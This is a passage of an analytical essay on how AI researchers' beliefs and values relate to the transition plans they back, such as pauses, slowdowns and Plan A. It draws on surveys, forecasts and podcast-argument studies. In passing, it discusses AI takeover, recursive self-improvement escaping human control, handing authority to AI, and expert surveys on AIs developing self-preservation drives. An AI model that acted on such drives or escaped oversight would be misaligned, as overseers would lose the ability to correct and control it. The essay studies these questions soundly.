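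Plan A asked for much more than the 2025 list, although Kokotajlo's dates were not much earlier than they had been when *AI 2027* came out. Some of the difference is only in the level of detail, because AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* had already included a US–China agreement with inspectors and promised specific advice for governments in the team's next project.

The median may also be the wrong number to track. The team says it has believed throughout that superintelligence *might* come soon, so people should prepare for it. One member with a median of about 2032 still gave AGI by 2027 a 15 to 20% chance. Moving the median by two or three years barely affects an argument for preparing that rests on that possibility. Similarly, in the halt-or-proceed example, someone with a threshold of 40% can go from 70% to 50% without changing plans, even though the difficulty of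 alignment is still a crux for them.

The August change came from reconsidering the effect of an action and its chance of being adopted, and had little to do with dates. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. They were also responding to an open letter from a week earlier, in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

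The team's November position is a better test, because the August proposal contained a prediction about how beliefs might affect the plan. The proposal offered four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors. The team added that it might be best to skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. By November those capabilities seemed close, and the team's ideal was an industry-wide pause.

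This is how a crux should behave, but more than the dates had changed. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments about slowing down, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. An industry-wide pause was probably a more realistic request after that.

The new dates also affected which actions were still available. In *AI 2040*, the American president chooses a plan in 2029, which would be too late if AI takes over AI research in 2027. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose that, from January 2027, companies be allowed to use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate this would gain about a year, which they say governments should use to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's Plan S. The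 team now proposes a very different first step towards almost the same goal.

### The joint statement a year later

The forecasts that the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor both endorsed have held up unevenly. They predicted that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, but it did so more than two years before then. The *AI 2027* team has nearly or entirely abandoned the forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, since it now sees a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

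The shared forecasts about benchmarks and booking flights are almost impossible to refute, because they cover only what the five thought *possible* or wouldn't find very surprising. Both success and failure would be consistent with them.

The failed forecast doesn't seem to have reduced support for the shared policies. Larsen and Dean's proposal, for example, relies on companies disclosing how they use their computing power and on independent auditors checking the figures. The Asterisk statement had called such measures "sensible in any possible future world", so one failed forecast was no reason to drop them.

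Narayanan has kept his main forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the normal technology framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take this possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

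Later in the year, Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its research tasks. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated what appears to be the same chart and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan didn't think the chart implied that an intelligence explosion was anywhere close. He pointed to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He didn't rely on his own team's evidence that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, because those weaknesses might soon disappear. Better AI therefore doesn't count against his view unless it removes the human bottleneck.

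Narayanan's policy emphasis did shift. In 2025, he and Kapoor treated recursive self-improvement as a side issue, and the joint statement asked governments to look out only for *secret* attempts at it. In the note on Anthropic's chart, he describes a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, as the point where human control could break down. He calls this loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

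The two sides now agree more about what to regulate, even though their forecasts have moved further apart. Their disagreement about dates therefore can't explain their earlier disagreement over this policy. They could still disagree about how strict the rule should be, and Narayanan wants to preserve a human bottleneck that Lifland and colleagues expect to disappear within about a year.

### When only one of them moves

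Arnold once changed plans without becoming more worried about alignment. He had been trying to increase the number of people who think seriously about the problem, but put this on hold when he came to think it was possible to shift public debate towards a pause. He was impressed by the readership of *AI 2027* and by the national security figures who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. His earlier plan also wasn't making much progress. The belief that changed was closer to *q* than to *p* in the halt-or-proceed example.

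Amodei's plan has changed too. He now proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement, which goes well beyond voluntary good practice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. But Amodei still thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He may have changed his mind about which choices those are, or about what governments and competitors would accept.

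Forecasts can also change without leading to a new plan. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects an earlier prediction about how much longer the tasks AI can complete are when the results are easy and cheap to check. The author had expected these tasks to be about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the factor seems to be around 20. The author now expects faster progress this year. That is a reason to act sooner, but it doesn't by itself favour a halt over Plan A or over more safety research.

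The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast and recommendation came together. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people announcing new views are belatedly reacting to evidence they already had. If so, people may announce a new belief well after it began to affect their plans, and nobody can tell from the announcements whether the belief or the plan changed first.

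### An evening at Harvard

These people all chose when to announce a change of mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) instead reports surveys of an audience before and after it heard the case for concern. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both surveys.

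One question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The answer is more useful than an overall forecast for choosing a plan, because it estimates the risk of *not* intervening. Another question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| | Before | After |
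|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The medians make the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

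Beliefs and priorities therefore rose together in the group as a whole, but not necessarily in the same people. About eleven more people strongly agreed with the priority statement after the event, but it's unclear whether they were among the 29 whose risk estimates went up. Kestin and Soares report that people who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident, but they don't report a correlation between changes in risk estimates and changes in priority.

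There was also no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answers they think the speaker wants, even anonymously, and this audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Agreement on the priority question could not rise much, since 93% agreed at the start.

The larger problem is that the priority question doesn't distinguish between plans. Someone who strongly agrees can want a halt, a slowdown or a careful company to lead. The question's wording comes from a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were all building AI.

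A better experiment would randomly give some people an argument about a single belief, such as how hard alignment is, and give others an unrelated argument. Both groups would then choose between specific plans, and choose again a few weeks later. If the argument changed the belief a lot but didn't change the choices, the belief probably wouldn't be a crux for most of them. If both changed, the experimenters would still have to rule out that the argument affected the choices in some other way, such as by increasing trust in the person making it.

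### Plans made to survive a change of mind

A plan that stays the same while its author's beliefs change can look like evidence that the beliefs were only decoration. But the author may have chosen the plan because it works under many different beliefs. Suppose that self-improvement will be either fast or slow, and that two policies have these net benefits, in percentage points of risk:

| Policy | If self-improvement is fast | If it is slow |
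|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | +4 | +1 |
| Industry-wide pause | +12 | −6 |

Audits are better than doing nothing whatever the chance of fast self-improvement, so someone could go from 5% to 95% and rightly keep supporting them. The pause is different. It beats audits only when the chance of fast self-improvement, *f*, satisfies

$$12f-6(1-f)>4f+(1-f)$$

which means that *f* is above about 47%. If a person can choose only one policy, speed is a crux for the choice between these two but not for the choice between audits and nothing.

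Several policy lists aim for the first kind of choice. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* looks for actions that are urgent across different AI futures, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to publish how far they have automated their own research, which would help outsiders forecast and regulate. Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to whole plans. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

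Someone who would keep a plan whatever happened can also use robustness as an excuse. Readers can more easily tell real robustness from this excuse if the author explained beforehand why certain news wouldn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor did this when they told readers that GPT-5's weak reception was no reason to adopt their view, and the joint statement did the same for transparency. Readers have much less reason to believe an author who first says that a plan never depended on a forecast after the forecast has failed.

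## Do researchers' beliefs predict the policies they support?

The few researchers who announce their changes of mind can't represent the thousands of people who do AI research. Surveys reach far more of them, but readers often overinterpret the results. A survey can easily show that researchers' beliefs differ. It is harder to show that researchers with different beliefs also support different policies, and few surveys report this. Crux mapping needs even stronger evidence that beliefs predict policy support among people with the same values and the same kind of employer, because otherwise values or employers could explain both the beliefs and the policy support. No survey seems to have tested this yet.

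### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year, and 111 answered. Most invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

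Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They also said when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. This was the only policy question, and it doesn't cover most of the differences between the transition plans. For example, supporters of Plan A and supporters of a decades-long halt could both choose "eventually, but not soon".

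The answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. In this sample, these beliefs correlated with people's policy preference about when, if ever, to build AGI. On a five-point scale, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. These averages are not adjusted for values or employer.

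Some of the statements are poor measures of belief. For example, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The statement closest to a question of values, that some AIs might have a welfare people should care about, had little correlation with the others.

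### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Most respondents hardly knew AI safety vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with different aims will tend to seek the same intermediate goals. Field's abstract reports that 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

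Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. However, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated is weak (−0.23), so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It's also possible that people read about AI safety because they are already worried.

The mix of people in the sample could produce a correlation of this size by itself. Field's percentages and averages fit a group of only seven or eight safety researchers, who gave the "overstated" statement an average of 1.57, compared with about 3.27 for everyone else. If familiarity made no difference *within* either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be

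$$r=\frac{w(1-w)\,d_x\,d_y}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

Here *w* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages on each question, and *σ* is the standard deviation. The share is about 8%, and agreement has a gap of −1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.19. If the safety researchers were also 2.5 points more familiar with the concept, with a standard deviation of 1.3, the result would be −0.2. Both familiarity figures are plausible guesses. A handful of people from a single fellowship might therefore account for most of the link.

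The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, an introduction to the arguments should have had some effect, so this result counts slightly against that explanation. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between two texts, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

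### The surveys of conference authors

The research group AI Impacts runs much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on two of them. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues responded, a response rate of 15% among those with a working email address. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a 17% response rate.

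In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% chose the current pace and 39% chose faster. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

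Grace and colleagues report these answers separately, so the 38% who saw a substantial risk and the 35% who preferred slower progress could be almost the same people or entirely different people. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, and every respondent received the question about long-run effects, so anyone could work out the overlap. That would show whether respondents who saw a substantial risk were more likely to prefer slower progress, but not whether values explain the connection.

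In the survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% in both academia and industry. This is only a partial answer about employers, because the share of people from industry among respondents was just 61% of their share among non-respondents. "Industry" also covers every kind of company, not just those building the most advanced AI.

The survey offers some evidence linking familiarity with concern. People who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. An appendix table shows a much bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but those figures are hard to reconcile with 38% for the whole sample. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject *because* they are concerned. Many respondents also had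 their own version of the unfamiliarity explanation, with 55% saying that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Researchers sometimes publish findings on beliefs and on policy views in separate papers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, gives the forecasts of 296 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019, while the team published its findings on ethics and governance in 2021. Neither kind of result can show how beliefs and policy views are related.

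### Newer panels and interviews

Groups with similar forecasts can still support different policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions. The two groups' forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience did not differ significantly, yet 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split 41% to 40%. The forecasts don't explain that gap, but another belief may explain part of it, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether forecasts predict policy views within either group.

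The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts monthly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public, and to find out why people hold them.

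LEAP asks panellists to forecast policy rather than say which policies they support. In the ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They also forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, but whether someone expects a restriction doesn't show whether they want one. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, but these estimates don't show which plans the experts would support.

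For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all participants favoured transparency, but they were divided over "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Objections were mostly about whether red lines would work. One researcher at a leading AI company thought verification would be "a nightmare", and a forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it captures the danger. So the belief that automation is dangerous did little to predict participants' views on red lines, and beliefs about the policy's effects seemed to matter more.

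*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 about what would happen and what people should do about it. These look like the right questions for relating beliefs to policies, but not every topic came up in every interview, so someone who didn't mention a view may still have held it. Everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews can't show how much belief in that risk affects policy views.

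| Survey | Do beliefs differ? | Do beliefs go with policy views? | Is this still true with values and employer held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Yes | Yes, for when to build AGI | Not tested |
| Grace and colleagues | Yes | Not reported, but the data are public | Not tested |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Yes | Only compared between researchers and the public | Not tested |
| LEAP | The panel aims to measure this | No policy preferences in the ninth wave | Not tested |
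| Field and colleagues (interviews) | Yes | Described but not measured | Not tested |

### Why a correlation isn't enough

In a hypothetical survey of 200 people, half work for safety organisations and half for AI companies. The correlation between their beliefs and the policies they support could come entirely from where they work.

| Employer | Favour a slowdown, among people who think the risk is high | Favour a slowdown, among people who think the risk is low |
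|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| AI company | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Across the whole sample, people who think the risk is high are 36 percentage points more likely to favour a slowdown, but among people with the same kind of employer, the belief makes no difference. Values could produce the same pattern, and few surveys measure them.

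Comparing only people with the same employer can also hide a real effect of their beliefs. Participants at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join such companies. If a belief leads someone to take a job, and the job then affects the policies they support, the comparison misses that part of the belief's influence.

People may also adopt beliefs that suit the policy they already want, which would strengthen the correlation that Field found.

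Researchers' beliefs are also harder to measure than where they work. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the chance of human-level performance by certain years, and the other half for the number of years until the chance reached certain levels. Answers to the first question implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while answers to the second implied 17 years. A statistical model that includes a noisy measure of beliefs and an accurate record of employers will tend to underestimate how strongly beliefs predict policy support.

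### A survey that would settle more

A better survey would measure beliefs, values, temperament, employer and policy preferences in the same people. It should ask respondents to rank specific plans, such as a global halt, a verified slowdown, careful development by a leading company and ordinary regulation. It should also ask how difficult alignment is, how long a halt would last and what each plan would achieve, wording each question in more than one way. To measure values, it could ask what risk of catastrophe a person would accept to get the benefits of AI ten years earlier. It would also need a short measure of temperament, such as general willingness to take risks, and a record of each person's current job, past employers and financial interests.

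The researchers would then predict each person's support for a plan twice, once from everything and once from everything except beliefs. *R²* is the share of the variation in support that a model explains, so the contribution of beliefs is

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{beliefs}}=R^2_{\text{everything}}-R^2_{\text{without beliefs}}$$

Suppose that beliefs alone explain 30% of the variation in policy support, the other measures alone explain 25%, and all of them together explain 40%. Beliefs then add 15 points to what the other measures explain, and the other measures add 10 points to what beliefs explain. The remaining 15 points could be due to either. Reporting only the 30% would therefore give twice the share that is clearly due to beliefs, so the study should report all three percentages.

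In that example, about 240 respondents would be enough to detect a single measure that adds two points. Comparing the contributions of beliefs and values would probably take well over a thousand. AI Impacts has recruited that many by offering $50 and keeping its invitations vague about the subject. Only about 10% of its respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the survey didn't mainly attract enthusiasts. A new survey would need to invite extra people from leading AI companies and safety organisations, since a random sample of conference authors would include few of them.

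The survey could test whether people fit their beliefs to their policies by asking a randomly chosen half about policy first and the rest about risk first. If halt supporters gave higher risk estimates when asked about policy first, stating a policy would be affecting the beliefs they report. People might also have adjusted their beliefs before taking the survey, which this test can't detect.

Following the same people over time would help more. LEAP already has a panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from wave one. People's values and employers usually change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain why someone's beliefs and preferred policy change together within a few months. AI progress also sometimes surprises experts. The Institute's *What Experts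 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best models to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed. If LEAP had asked panellists before and after that result which plans they supported, it could have checked whether the most surprised experts changed their preferred plans the most.

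## How much of the disagreement is about values?

Surveys have not yet made clear whether researchers with different values support different plans. People also reveal their values when they argue, so Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to look for value conflicts in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about what is good or bad.

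### What language models found in 491 podcast episodes

The episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, independently summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then split each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and added unstated premises that the argument needed. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and produced the final one.

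The models sorted premises into five types. A factual premise is about the present or past, a forecast is about the future, and a causal premise is about what leads to what. A definitional premise is about what a term means, and an evaluative premise is about whether something is good or bad.

The researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. For these pairs, they looked for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same proposition. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled another one, and a root otherwise.

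For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate catastrophic risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots: whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance. They also disagree about whether developers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step, but that disagreement is derivative because it depends on how gradually capabilities arrive.

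| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
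| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | About 5.5% | About 4% |

Causal premises and forecasts account for two thirds of the root divergences but less than two fifths of the premises. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the last two columns would match. The share of evaluative divergences is 5.4 percentage points below its baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.9 points. Some evaluative divergences aren't about morality, because the researchers also count disputes over standards of evidence as evaluative. For example, the premise from Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is about how much evidence a claim needs.

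In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, evaluative premises account for 33.4% of the divergences but only 25.6% of all premises. Definitions also cause a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Eugenia Kuyda has measurements to support her argument that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute them, but thinks real human contact is preferable. The method can therefore detect a conflict over values when there is one. But this debate contains only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions, and neither the evaluative nor the definitional excess is statistically significant.

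### Did the models miss unstated values?

Koçak and colleagues raise the objection that people often don't state their values, so a study of what they say might mistake silence for agreement. They reply first that the models fill in unstated premises, so the 42.5% of evaluative premises in the study that speakers left unstated could still show up as divergences. They also reply that the adversarial collaboration, which gave unstated values many chances to surface, likewise traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts.

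The first reply covers only the values that an argument needs. The case that AI is unlikely to cause extinction doesn't need a view on how much freedom or wealth people should give up to prevent it, so extracting that case did not require the models to add one. The models were also instructed to keep a guest's ethical beliefs in the summary only if the guest had used them to support a view about AI. Two doctoral students checked the extraction and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries, so they would not have noticed values that the summaries left out.

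The second reply has the same gap, because the forecasting study measured its participants' views on risk, not on plans. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control is impossible. Both are claims about the world, so we would expect a low share of evaluative divergences whether or not values divide the people who write plans. Koçak and colleagues note that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but two people can agree on that and still differ about what to sacrifice to avoid it.

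One of the study's examples suggests that values may matter more when a conclusion is closer to a recommendation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Altman thinks this is no cause for concern, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root divergences are evaluative: whether the change is desirable on balance, and whether it calls for urgent action even if people gain on average. This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, and only 6.7% of root divergences in the whole debate about jobs are evaluative.

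The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* stated that neither the dispute about existential risk nor the one about jobs involves significant disagreement on moral values. The revised paper claims more cautiously that evaluative divergences are never the largest source of conflict, which fits the evidence better. To find out how much values matter to transition plans, researchers would have to apply the method to the plans themselves, whose conclusions are recommendations.

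### Values that separate the plans

At least six questions of value divide people who write or criticise transition plans. One is how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues would halt at a 10% chance of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a colleague whom Hubinger publicly backed, decided to leave. Their choices alone don't show whether Hubinger accepts more risk than Coxon or believes that staying makes a catastrophe less likely.

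Another question is how to weigh people alive now against future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them, so on this view a long halt would do enormous harm. Someone who cares equally about people who might live thousands of years from now will usually put more weight on avoiding extinction than avoiding delay.

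Plans also differ in how much liberty they would give up. MIRI's treaty would restrict some research, and Plan A would open data centres to foreign inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs about risk. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, started a blog whose central question is how a free society can "preserve individual rights and agency" as AI advances (Ball 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). A person who shares these priorities could accept MIRI's estimate of the risk and still oppose banning research.

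The concentration of power raises a related problem. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a split between AI companies over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. That is a disagreement about which policy would be safer, but it becomes one about values when people differ over whose power they would tolerate. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Amodei as wanting to "arm democracies with AI". Someone else might think that even a democratic government would be too powerful if it had a monopoly on superintelligence.

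The Truthdig essay, by the philosopher Émile Torres, is mainly about who may decide for everyone. Torres argues that AI companies are racing to build superintelligence without the people's consent. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In Plan A, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments set the ceiling on capabilities together. Landemore's assembly could choose any pace, from a halt to a race, so a supporter of her proposal could reject Plan A even if it set exactly the pace they would have chosen. Ngo's complaint about the handover in Plan A is also partly about consent.

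### Should AI ever govern?

In *AI 2040*, the world begins handing control to AI in 2040, so the plan also has to take a position on whether AI should ever govern. The leaders of several AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases people should. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show AI drives more safely, it makes sense for people to drive far less.

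Leaders of other companies rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. Axios stood by its report. The dispute is partly about wording, because people can describe both uses of AI as handing decisions to AI.

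The question is clearer without that phrase: should people let AI govern if it would govern better than they do? According to Mills, Amodei had already said that people will often want to keep control, even where AI would choose better. In his reply, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued on religious grounds that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Evidence that AI is competent would not change either position, which is a good sign that they are about values.

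Some people who expect AI to govern don't want it to. Dean Ball says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over as the driving force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, someone could write a plan that includes a handover while disliking the idea as much as he does, and disagree with him only about whether it is inevitable.

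The stated values may also have little effect on what the companies do. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his competitors, but all these companies are building AI that does more and more work without supervision. Their leaders' views on government therefore don't yet lead to different plans for the next few years, though they could matter much more to a plan that runs to 2040.

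### Same beliefs, opposite answers

Economic models make it possible to change a person's values while keeping their beliefs fixed. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, that maximises

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *c₀* is consumption per person today. The function *u* gives the value of a year of life at each level of consumption, with death counting as zero. The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how good life is if it does.

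One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below *g/δ*, the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so Jones puts today's value at 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g/δ* is 10. People should use the AI until they are rich enough for the value to reach 10.

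How long this takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. With today's consumption set at 1, the ratio is then 6 + ln *c*, and it reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. The ratio is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. They should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk of extinction.

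The formula also shows what would happen if these two people had to choose between 20 years of AI and none. They agree that 20 years would make people 7.4 times richer and carry an 18% risk of extinction. Both give life today a value of 6. The value of going ahead is

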